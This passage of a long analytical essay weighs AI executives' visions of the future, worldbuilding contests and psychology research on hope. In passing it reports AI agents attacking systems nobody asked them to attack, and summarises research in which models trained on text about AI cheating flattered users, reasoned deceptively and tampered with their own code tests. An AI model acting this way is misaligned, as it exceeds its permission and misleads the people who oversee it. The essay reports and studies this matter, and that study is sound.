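Amodei's proposal is the most specific. In his plan, the democracies secure their supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to them. They use their lead to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to any country that supports their strategy of promoting democracy. More and more countries accept, until the worst adversaries are isolated and find it better to take the deal than to fight. Amodei hopes the result could be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

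Zuckerberg contrasts his vision with another kind of centralisation, in which a few systems do all the valuable work and humanity lives on handouts from them. But if personal assistants run on Meta's computers and the company can change what they know or recommend, power over a billion assistants is still quite concentrated, however personal each one feels to its owner.

Altman wants superintelligence spread widely only after alignment is solved. He leaves the rules to a public conversation that he thinks should start soon. In July 2026, more than a year after the essay, he said he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in over a decade, which Fortune took to mean what comes after superintelligent AI.

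*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's second long essay, goes much further into the question of power. In it he asks how civilisation can survive its adolescence and reach the maturity his first essay described. He describes five dangers: AI systems that act against people, individuals who use AI to kill on a huge scale, governments or companies that use it to seize power, economic upheaval, and unforeseen side effects. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

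He also ranks the actors most likely to use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by the democracies that lead in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, which he finds "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. A company could, for example, use its products to manipulate its millions of users. He still wants a democratic coalition to be the strongest power in AI, but he now adds that its members should never use AI for mass surveillance of their own people or for mass propaganda. He also wants them to take extreme care with autonomous weapons, because a handful of people might be enough to command a drone army.

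The economic chapter is gloomier than anything in the 2024 essay. Amodei thinks the economy could grow 10–20% a year while personal fortunes reach well into the trillions of dollars. He points out that democracy depends partly on the economy needing people, and that it may lose this support once AI does the work. He proposes progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies, and large-scale giving by the rich. But he sees all such measures as ways to gain time until, he hopes, AI can help redesign markets, so even the essay that covers the transition in the most detail relies on AI for the last stage.

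### Talking their book

The visions tend to suit the companies' businesses. Meta sells smart glasses, and people wear them in the future Zuckerberg describes. OpenAI sells access to AI, and Altman wants it to be everywhere. Anthropic supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, and Amodei wants democracies armed with it. The predictions could still be true, but they may leave out outcomes that would be bad for the company making them.

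Critics have questioned the executives' motives. A generally pro-technology newsletter post, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and counts his essay's soothing title as part of the persuasion. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher. It puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000, summarizes its message as AI being all upside, and finds that many of Altman's statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches". North also admitted to a cynical thought about Amodei, that his essay about cures might have been meant to show that Anthropic, which had a reputation for public virtue, was also a sound business.

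A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Outsiders can check specific claims, but the essays differ a good deal in how specific they are. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024), an admiring review, prefers Amodei to Altman because Amodei goes into specifics. A biologist can dispute the claim that clinical trials would go ten times faster much more easily than the claim that everyone will get "better stuff". Amodei wrote that a group of experts in biology, economics and international relations should produce a better version of his essay. They would be more credible messengers than he is, at least if no AI company paid them.

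Defenders also point out that these companies publish frightening warnings, which is an unusual way to sell a product. Sceptics answer that warnings can also work as advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. But people with less to gain give similar warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and former employees who risked their stock options by speaking out.

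A better test is whether a proposal goes against the interests of the person making it. Amodei may be sincere in wanting to keep advanced chips out of China, but doing so would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his position is weak evidence about his motives. His support for taxes on AI companies is stronger evidence, as is the promise by Anthropic's co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth, though nobody can check for years whether they keep it.

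Amodei's candour towards the American government is harder to judge. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that people warned him against criticising the government's AI policy, and that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year he did so. He offers this as encouragement to other companies, but it also means that speaking out had so far done Anthropic little harm.

### A happy ending for one side

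Even a sincere vision can do harm if it promises victory to one side. The physicist Max Tegmark made this objection to Amodei's coalition in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West scales up quickly to win, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If either side finishes, both lose control to the machines, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least ends up better off than the loser.

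The argument depends on whether anyone learns to control AGI in time. If someone does, the winner takes all, and each side has an incentive to race whatever its rival does. A commenter on Tegmark's post thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI or living under permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger, and suspected that Amodei worried much more about authoritarian rule. Amodei's later writing is consistent with that. He calls misaligned AI a real risk but rejects the view that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable, whereas he says AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him.

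Tegmark's own positive vision is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. It could speed up progress in medicine, prevent road deaths and make energy cleaner. AGI would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk for regulators, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. Each country would adopt such standards to protect itself, as it does with drugs and aircraft. The United States and China could then align their rules and press other countries to follow.

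This has the advantage of not requiring Washington and Beijing to trust each other at the start, but each government still has to believe that uncontrolled AGI would hurt it even if it got there first. It has also become harder to distinguish a tool from something more. In September 2026, Amodei described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Companies had been selling agents of this general kind as tools.

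Scholars of international relations call a broader version of this worry the security dilemma. One country arms to protect itself, its rival can't be sure of the motive and arms in response, and both end up less safe. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs called Amodei's idea of good democracies that must stop bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". In its view, other countries should care most about whether a government is aggressive abroad, and they can't tell that just from its being autocratic at home.

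In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that autocracy will become as unworkable as feudalism did after the Industrial Revolution. An official in Beijing who took this seriously would have a reason to race even if he never wanted to dominate another country. The offer of shared medicine would not reassure him much, because accepting it would mean no longer competing with governments that hope to see his own disappear.

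Amodei argues that a democracy without powerful AI would be helpless against drone swarms and AI-run cyberattacks, because only comparably powerful AI can defend against them. He adds that nuclear weapons may not deter an attacker who can find submarines or disable early-warning satellites, and that whoever leads may become impossible to catch because each generation of AI helps to build the next. These are good reasons for democracies to avoid falling behind, but weaker reasons to announce that their goal is military superiority and a change in how other countries govern themselves, because that announcement gives rivals a motive to compete.

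Another defence is that a leader with a long lead can slow down and still stay ahead. Anthropic argued in 2026 that tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. A country could use such a lead to work on safety, but a vision of victory gives it a reason to use it to win instead. By September 2026 Amodei had added to his plan an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows. He still wants to maintain export controls on China while seeking its cooperation.

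### Whether, or only how

Altman writes that the takeoff has started, and Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, objected to this language in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025. In a passage in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he warns that once we accept AGI as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built" and concede, without noticing, that a small group of technologists should determine our future. He also finds it suspicious that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it.

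The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar argument about the wider "common sense" around AI. It argues that people come to see AI as having its own momentum and as essential to American prosperity and dominance, so challenging its present course looks futile and unpatriotic.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists among the obstacles to a good future an "opt-out problem", in which people refuse the benefits of AI, and he compares these people to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. North replied that someone might sensibly refuse AI in social media and accept it in medicine. Treating refusal as an obstacle assumes in advance what the public should want.

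O'Sullivan also described superintelligence as a forecast from "corridors of power" with little scientific consensus behind it, but that part of his case has held up less well. Seven months later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter on tools for pacing, which reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. O'Sullivan might discount the signatories too, because they work for the industry, but they were asking for a way to slow it down, which people trying to exaggerate its momentum would be unlikely to do.

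Their letter also explains better what "inevitable" could mean. It describes companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and without the tools to coordinate a slowdown. Fast progress may then be inevitable for any one company but still a choice for all of them collectively. If leaders described inevitability this way, they would be making an argument for an agreement.

Amodei now puts more weight on choice than he once did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of developers and societies, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The choices he has in mind are mostly about how to build AI. He calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not get there first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that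 safe AI was impossible, which leaves that decision with Anthropic. Mowshowitz complains in his review that Amodei feels obliged to open with stories of AI's great potential, and that he asserts, without really arguing for it, that all will be well if everyone does their job.

### Six weeks in November

A company's conduct is better evidence than its essays, which are easy to write. Anthropic's conduct is unusually easy to test because Amodei says he wants other companies to copy it, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This can work without a shared picture of the future, since a rival only has to dislike losing good staff.

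Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company at the front has more influence over the others, but it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to race to the top, and pulls others into both races. He considers this a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's idea of the top is still woefully inadequate, as he believes it is.

The November essay came with a training delay, from November to January, which Anthropic wanted mainly so that it could secure the next model's weights (the file of numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve the model's alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. A commenter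 on StanislavKrym's post thought readers were missing other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate how much delay the measures would cause. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

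| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Training run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait, near the low end of what Amodei wants in law | Superintelligence: 126 days |

The first figure is so small because research continues while the training run is delayed. Lifland thinks it is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods have a larger effect, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a great deal by studying existing models. By these estimates, the delayed run provides less than 1% of one extra year. Even a legal 60-day wait would provide about a third of it.

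The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) concluded that this comparison had been too generous and that the reduced speed was more like 85 km/h.

This somewhat understates the value of the delayed run, since Anthropic's stated aim was to secure and align one model better, and six weeks may help with that even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Lifland, who wants AI research paused as soon as possible, still calls the essay a step in the right direction and sees value in practising a waiting period. The figures also all come from one family of models and carry wide uncertainty. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for the delayed run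 to gain the year that Amodei wanted.

The delay is harder to read as a signal to rivals. Launching six weeks late may well lose the company customers, but if its research hardly slows, it gives up little of its position in the race that worries everyone. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise gives rivals no proof that the company made a sacrifice.

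A rival could learn more from another of Anthropic's commitments. In September it promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. By November it had begun working with them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. If the evaluators can publish what they find, a rival can check whether Anthropic keeps its promises without relying on its essays.

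## What have worldbuilding exercises and calls for hopeful stories produced?

Amodei wanted experts in biology, economics and international relations to write a better version of his essay. Other organisations have been trying something similar since 2020, with economists, novelists, students and film-makers. Most of them used worldbuilding, which means inventing a detailed, consistent future, usually with a timeline of how it came about. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, held in 2022, asked for worlds that could plausibly develop from the present one. Entrants could choose a hopeful future over a more likely one because they didn't have to make predictions.

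### Working backwards from 2045

Backcasting turns an imagined world into a plan. It starts from the desired future and asks what must have happened just before it, then what must have happened before that, until it reaches something a person could do now. Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet* breaks the exercise into steps. (Existential Hope is a programme of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies.) Students are to:

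1. describe their world of 2035 in two or three sentences;
2. write down what happened in 2030 and 2033 to bring it about, and what marked success in 2035;
3. name an obstacle, and other paths the world could have taken;
4. name one action that somebody could take today;
5. say which part of the plan may be too idealistic, and how to make it more realistic.

*To Light*, which won first prize in the 2022 contest, shows what this can achieve. Its sole author, Mako Yass, is a programmer from Auckland who calls himself a "stray philosopher-designer". Future of Life Institute's *Imagine a World*, a podcast about the winning entries, describes his 2045. Dove-shaped drones hand out an AI-designed pill that wipes out most diseases, every human holds an almost equal share of all resources, and some people have moved to vast structures around the sun. Read backwards, the history of this world goes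 roughly as follows:

- The cures came from advanced AI that was safe.
- An international network of the best human thinkers had built it, working together in highly secured virtual spaces.
- They had joined forces because of a fright. A research team had tested a new AI system and found that it expected humans to go extinct within 50 years of its release.
- The team could find this out because somebody had invented tests that reveal what an AI system intends and expects.

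The task today is therefore to work on such tests and get developers to agree to use them before release. People who find the pill repellent could still want the tests. A warning also unites the rivals in Yass's world, and they can cooperate without sharing his picture of 2045.

The step from fright to alliance is the weakest. A government that saw the same test result might build its own system in secret, and a system dangerous enough to cause alarm might hide what it expected. Yass acknowledges that he has "no concrete ideas" about how his version of mind uploading would work, and that nobody yet knows how to assign everyone an equal share of future resources.

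Yass also wrote dissenters into his world, who refuse the pill and tell each other that it comes from a flesh-eating organism. He thinks a positive future must leave room for them, but he regards each of their deaths as a tragedy, and much of his plot is therefore about efforts to change their minds.

### One set of rules, 144 worlds

Yass competed against 143 other teams in the Future of Life Institute's Worldbuilding Contest, which drew 352 people from 44 countries. According to the institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, there was a first prize of $20,000, two second prizes of $10,000 each, and smaller awards of as little as $1,000. Each team had to submit a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one statistic for every year, two short stories about a day in 2045, a piece of art, music or video, and answers to more than a dozen questions.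 The questions included how the world had avoided an AI arms race, how it had kept AGI under control, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% could expect to live.

Every world also had to meet the same conditions. By 2045, AGI has existed for at least five years and is transforming the economy sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China have maintained a steady but uneasy balance of power. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

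Some readers of the announcement thought that no plausible world could fit these rules. One strongly expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, after which the world would no longer have recognisable great powers in an uneasy balance. This reader worried that stories that followed the rules would teach people false assumptions. One of the people responsible for the rules replied that they had wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting", and had changed one thing at a time. He added that forecasters on Metaculus then gave about a 20% chance that superintelligence would take more than five years to follow AGI. Yass says he entered mainly because he saw people call the task impossible.

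The larger difficulty is that the rules assume the cooperation that a shared vision is supposed to bring about. The institute said it had fixed the outcome so that entrants would concentrate on how to reach it, which is reasonable for an exercise in backcasting. But it means that 144 teams describing great powers at peace is not evidence that they independently concluded peace was likely, or even that they would have put it first.

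*AI Worldbuilding Contest*, by Namgyal and Hanschke, is one third-place team's account of how it worked. The team was five friends with ties to Bristol and Edinburgh, including two doctoral students and a civil servant. They met weekly, and each wrote a story about a day in their own life in 2045. Before they imagined any world, they discussed at length who the future was supposed to be hopeful for. In their world, AGI is expensive, a few companies own it, and an international system regulates it. They added a disclaimer that people could still use their solutions to do harm.

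### Six visions and a quarrel about work

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the business adviser Charles-Edouard Bouée launched the World Economic Forum's project Positive AI Economic Futures in April 2020, on the assumption that AI will eventually do the great majority of what people now call work. In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI*, they feared that even a rich version of that world might feel like a cruise ship, with humanity as the passengers.

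More than 150 people took part in online workshops and interviews, including the novelists Madeline Ashby and Ken Liu and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Russell and Susskind (2021), in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*, summarise what came out:

| Vision | What the world is like | How to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prosperity | The world economy is ten times larger and people everywhere share the gains | A global tax regime, better unemployment insurance |
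| Realigned companies | Big firms build AI for humanity's benefit and hold no excessive power | New ownership structures, antitrust policy |
| Flexible labour markets | People move into newly created professions | Retraining, stronger safety nets |
| Human-centric AI | Society decides against excessive automation | Taxes on automation, incentives for AI that needs workers |
| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do the dull and dangerous work | Stronger unions, workers on company boards |
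| Civic flourishing | People need paid work less and find meaning elsewhere | Universal basic income |

Russell and Susskind say that none of the six is "unambiguously achievable or desirable". The fourth and the sixth nearly contradict each other, since one protects paid work from machines and the other welcomes its decline. Participants were divided on the same question. Some thought people freed from jobs would explore, volunteer and improve themselves, and usually supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Others called this an admission of failure, because it assumes most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. They expected people to earn a living from services that others prefer to get from a human, such as therapy, tutoring and coaching.

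Russell and Susskind suggested that the world lacks an agreed target, perhaps because hardly anyone talks about what would be desirable. Their own workshops are some evidence against this, since a large group of informed people discussed the question and came away with a clearer disagreement. The evidence is limited because the project was meant only to start a discussion, and a longer process might have found more common ground. The two camps still seemed to agree on some needs, including schools very different from today's and a fair distribution of the gains from automation.

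The World Economic Forum has since also tried an approach that doesn't require companies to decide which future they want. Its *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, from January 2026, describes four possible situations in 2030 and looks for "no-regret" strategies, which should work in any of them.

### Tools or decentralisation

The Foresight Institute has used worldbuilding mainly to teach. In *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, Beatrice Erkers, the director of its Existential Hope programme, announced a free online course that needs no technical background. The lecturers include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, elte admits that the course probably offers no new ideas to people who already worry about AI. It is meant to bring in newcomers.

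The course starts from a less comfortable scenario than the 2022 contest did. In its 2035, automation has badly disrupted office work, many people are being left behind, and policies such as a basic income have not kept up. But AI is "still a tool" under human direction, so students do not have to work out how people kept control of it.

AI Pathways, which the Foresight Institute published in August 2025, addresses that omitted question. Linda Petrini and Erkers wrote its two scenarios after interviewing experts and sending them drafts. In the first, developers build tool AI instead of AGI, much as Tegmark had proposed the year before. The second follows "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), in which many groups develop technology from the bottom up and favour whatever makes societies harder to attack.

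The institute named 13 contributors to each scenario, including Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but said that none of them necessarily endorsed the result. It also turned milestones from both scenarios into forecasting questions on Metaculus and offered $5,000 for the best comments. The questions are a useful addition to worldbuilding because they help outsiders see whether a hopeful future is becoming more or less likely.

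The two scenarios conflict, because a world that stops at tools needs someone who can prevent everyone else from going further, and a decentralised world is supposed to have no one that powerful. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) covers the trade-offs of decentralisation and ways to combine the two pathways. One combination might regulate the few companies that can train the largest models and leave everything else open. It would work only as long as dangerous models remained too expensive for anyone else to train.

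### Where the imagined worlds agree

The groups behind these exercises are not very independent, so any agreement among their futures is weaker evidence that a shared vision is within reach. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, explained its contest to the public, lectured on Foresight's course and contributed to AI Pathways. The Future of Life Institute lists both Foresight projects among its own. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, organised a film contest alongside the World Economic Forum's workshops, and its chief executive also lectures on the Foresight course.

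The most widespread agreement is about sharing wealth. The podcast's host, Guillaume Riesen, says that many of the contest entries included some form of universal basic income. The contest asked every team whether wealth in its imagined world was more or less equal than in 2022, but left the answer open. Yass went furthest, giving everyone an equal share of humanity's future resources and an excellent AI financial adviser so that the equality might last. Most of the Forum's participants also wanted the gains shared, though many disliked a basic income as the method. This agreement is encouraging for cooperation, because rivals who expect to share the benefits need less trust in each other to act carefully.

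There is also some agreement on international control of AI. Yass includes an alliance, and the Bristol and Edinburgh team includes international regulation. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner describes his team's entry, which won a second prize. In it, countries first make better decisions with the help of prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices show how likely each event seems. They then agree on a plan for building superintelligence safely. *Cities of Orare*, which later won first place in a challenge run by Existential Hope, describes a world in which AI-powered prediction markets spread across Africa and then the rest of the world. But prediction markets have long been popular in the communities that these contests reach, so their appearance in two winning worlds may reflect who entered more than what people around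 the world want.

The worlds differ most over who holds power, as do the company leaders. In the Future of Life Institute's description, *Core Central* has one advanced AI system for the entire planet and may leave nation states behind. In a finalist from Kenya, digital nations replace today's political divisions. Another entry keeps AGI away from practical affairs while narrower AI systems transform the world, and most people neither know nor care about the difference between the two. Wagner recommended one entry because it resembles a UN report, and Yass's for readers who prefer stories about hive minds orbiting the sun. A government that liked one of these worlds could easily regard another as a disaster.

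The exercises did not necessarily fail, because the organisers of the 2022 contest wanted policy ideas, new collaborators, and positive messages to put beside their warnings, and did not expect the entries to converge. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the contest, says that several of its policy initiatives began at an earlier worldbuilding event, the Augmented Intelligence Summit of 2019. This is the clearest claim that worldbuilding has changed a decision, but the institute does not name the initiatives and is judging its own work. Even if the claim is right, it is only about an advocacy group changing its own agenda, which is far easier than getting two competitors to change theirs at the same time.

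Worldbuilders who want to influence governments have since moved closer to policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan in AI 2040 "a wish list, a positive vision, a road map".

### $3.5 million for optimism

Few people will read a 23-year timeline, so some of the same organisations want films and stories that reach a mass audience. They complain that popular culture shows almost nothing but disaster, partly because disasters make better plots than things going well. They hope that people who can picture the benefits of AI will press politicians to make it safe, and that talented recruits will be more drawn to building something than to preventing a disaster.

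In *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* (2024), Lehman and Ngo try to define the vague phrase "beneficial AI" in terms of human wellbeing, while avoiding both strident optimism and strident pessimism. One reader added that, in governance, people who share no goal beyond avoiding catastrophe find it harder to see where they agree and disagree. A vision may therefore be worth writing even if it doesn't unite people, because it can reveal a disagreement while there is still time to settle it, as the Forum's workshops did with basic income.

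The largest recent prize is the Future Vision XPRIZE of 2026. When it opened, Fortune (2026) reported that anyone could submit a three-minute trailer or short film with a positive vision of the future. Five finalists would receive $100,000 each, and the winner would also get $2.5 million to make a full-length film. A further $500,000 in other prizes brought the total to $3.5 million. XPRIZE (2026) named four judges: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, the Google executive Mira Lane, and Rod Roddenberry, who runs Roddenberry Entertainment and whose father created *Star Trek*.

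The Future Vision XPRIZE drew more than 2,500 entries. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) describes the winner, in which an 11-year-old boy uses code to recreate his late mother's voice and character, and the resulting AI spreads across the town's networks and quietly looks after everyone. This may well make a moving film, but it is a peculiar guide to AI policy, because an AI spreading through a town's computers is the kind of event that safety researchers want to prevent. Judging by that outline, the future is good because the AI turns out to be kind, and the story doesn't depend on anyone having made sure that it would be.

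Google backed the competition as its "creative technology partner", asked for a "technology-forward" future, and suggested that entrants use its own AI film-making tool. The winner may be entirely sincere, but a public that distrusts essays by AI executives has some reason to be wary of films that an AI company helps to pay for.

Smaller prizes have fewer requirements. In 2026, Existential Hope offered $10,000 for the best short, shareable item about a realistic and hopeful future, such as a meme, a video of under two minutes or a thread of posts. The prize had run at least once before. Entrants could use AI tools but could not pay to promote their work, and the judges scored both accuracy and optimism. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute supported a competition for television pilots set in a positive future. Their themes had to include progress towards peace and a beneficial use of AI.

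Foresight Institute's *Hope Drop #34* answers the common objection that stories need conflict by saying that conflict does not require a dystopia. It points to the writer Jason Crawford's list of eight ways to have conflict in a future worth living in. Yass found a good example in the people who refuse his pill. He credits *Terra Ignota*, Ada Palmer's series of novels, with showing him how to find the tensions in a future where things go well.

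### A picture that saves meetings

XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* justifies the film prize on the grounds that *Star Trek* imagined handheld communicators, video calls and voice assistants long before anyone could buy them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because it leaves out the imagined devices that never arrived, and engineers might have built phones without the show.

Stephenson's essay *Innovation Starvation* (2011) had given a better account of how fiction could matter. A large laboratory may employ thousands of people who each understand a small part of the problem, and keeping their work consistent can require an overwhelming number of emails and presentations. Stephenson argued that a good science fiction story can do some of this coordination by providing a complete and coherent picture of the finished thing, such as Isaac Asimov's robots or Robert Heinlein's rocket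 ships. Engineers who have all read the story can then work towards the same object without a manager having to align them in repeated meetings.

In game theory terms, the fictional object is a focal point because each engineer can expect the others to know it. The mechanism is plausible, but Stephenson supported it only with examples and experience, and nobody can test how rocketry would have developed without Heinlein.

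It also applies best to people who are already on the same side. Engineers at one company want the project to succeed and lack only a shared picture of it. A more vivid story might only give rival AI companies a clearer target to race towards. To help them hold back, a story would need an equally memorable image of restraint, and *To Light*, with its tests, comes closer to one than *The Gifted* does. Arms control had such images. For example, people picture a red telephone between Washington and Moscow, although the real hotline was never a red telephone.

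### Stories that AI systems read

Stories could also affect safety without persuading anyone, because language models learn partly from what people write about AI. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score on a task, but did not demonstrate it. Models trained on documents saying that Claude often cheats flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tampered with the tests of their own code, though later training removed the most severe behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding invented documents about AI that behaves well cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about AI that behaves badly raised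 it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and a score on test questions is an imperfect guide to how a system behaves when it has real work and access. The helpful documents showed an AI making good choices, so a novel about a world without disease would not necessarily have the same effect. Developers can also generate millions of suitable documents without relying on novelists.

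## Does hope move people to act better than fear?

Amodei claims that fear alone does not motivate people enough and that they also need hope. Psychologists have run experiments on both parts of this claim. They usually report results as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If a message has a d of 0.3, a random person who received it will outscore a random person who did not about 58% of the time.

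### Writing down a utopia

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) tested whether thinking about an ideal society makes people more willing to change the real one. In one experiment with 201 Americans, three groups wrote a short description of their own utopia, while a fourth went straight to the questionnaire. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to do things such as volunteering or giving money for social change. The utopia groups averaged 4.76 and the fourth group 4.34 (d = 0.34). The utopia groups were also less satisfied with their society (d = 0.45) and thought it less fair (d = 0.50).

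Imagining a utopia might also be a form of escape, in which people daydream about a perfect world instead of trying to change this one. In three surveys covering 341 people, those who liked utopian thinking also reported a greater liking for escapism. But the experiment did not increase escapism, so the survey result may only reflect that people with active imaginations enjoy both. In a further experiment with 197 people, the control groups also wrote, either about an ordinary day or about their present society. Imagining a utopia still increased the desire to act, so writing alone did not cause the effect.

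This is the best experimental support for the motivation claim, but it has two large gaps. Participants stated their intentions minutes after writing, before they had to act on them. Each participant also described their own utopia, which they were unlikely to dislike. Two people in the same group may have wanted opposite worlds and come away equally keen to volunteer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of a vision that someone else has written and hopes rivals will share. A general wish for change could even make people impatient with safety rules that slow it down.

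*Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) examined which features of an imagined future are associated with support for it. Across eight studies, 595 people pictured a society after some change, such as one in 2050 that had limited climate change or legalised marijuana. They rated how it would differ from today in crime, inequality, education, technology, people's values and people's character. Only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral consistently predicted support for the change across all the topics.

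These studies measured associations, so people may expect a policy to make others kinder because they already favour it. If the expectation does drive the support, though, essays about cures and cheap energy mostly discuss the wrong subject. Altman's prediction that people will still love their families does concern how people will treat each other, but he predicts only that they will be no colder than they are now.

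### A city full of robots

Two experiments tested a vision close to the AI companies' own. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked people to imagine life in one of two future cities. In the first, advanced computers and robots meet almost every human need, and everyone is rich. The second runs on clean energy, leaves room for plants and animals, and has just enough wealth that nobody is poor. A control group described an ordinary day.

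In the first experiment, with 124 people, those who read about either city wanted social change no more than the control group did. Readers found the two cities similarly appealing (5.02 out of 7 for the green city and 4.50 for the robot city, a difference that could be due to chance). But among readers of the green description, liking the city was strongly associated with wanting social change (d = 0.89). Among readers of the robot description, the association was weaker and could be due to chance (d = 0.26).

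The participants then received a one-dollar bonus and could give any part of it to four charities. People who liked the green city were more likely to give to an environmental group. Liking the robot city did not predict giving to any of the charities, even though one was the Cancer Society.

The second experiment, with 288 people, suggested a reason. Readers of the green description were more likely to agree that ordinary people could help bring about the city it described, a belief psychologists call participative efficacy. (Efficacy in general is the belief that one can act on a problem, or that acting will help.) People who believed this more strongly were also more committed to protecting the environment. Most people have no part in developing robots, and earlier research had found that they expect technology to keep advancing whatever they do.

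That is a problem for a vision whose author also says the takeoff has started. If the future will arrive regardless, readers can only wait for it. AI engineers, however, can help build the robot city. The same essay might therefore leave the public idle and spur on the people who are racing, though nobody tested engineers in these experiments.

The comparison was not entirely fair, because several of the measures concerned the environment, which favours the green city, and the experimenters could control which city participants were assigned but not whether they liked it. Still, participants rated the robot city as less warm than their own ordinary lives. Given what Bain and colleagues found about warmth, this may be a second reason why the robot city did not motivate them.

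### How a pleasant picture can sap effort

Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University and the University of Hamburg, has spent decades gathering evidence that looks much worse for positive visions. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) distinguished two things that people tend to call optimism. They separated positive expectations, which are judgements that a good outcome is likely, from positive fantasies, which are enjoyable mental pictures of the outcome, whether or not the person thinks it likely.

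They measured both kinds of optimism in four groups of people who wanted something difficult, and checked weeks, months or years later who had got it. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, each adjusted for the other kind of optimism.

| What people wanted | Who they were | Expecting it | Fantasising about it |
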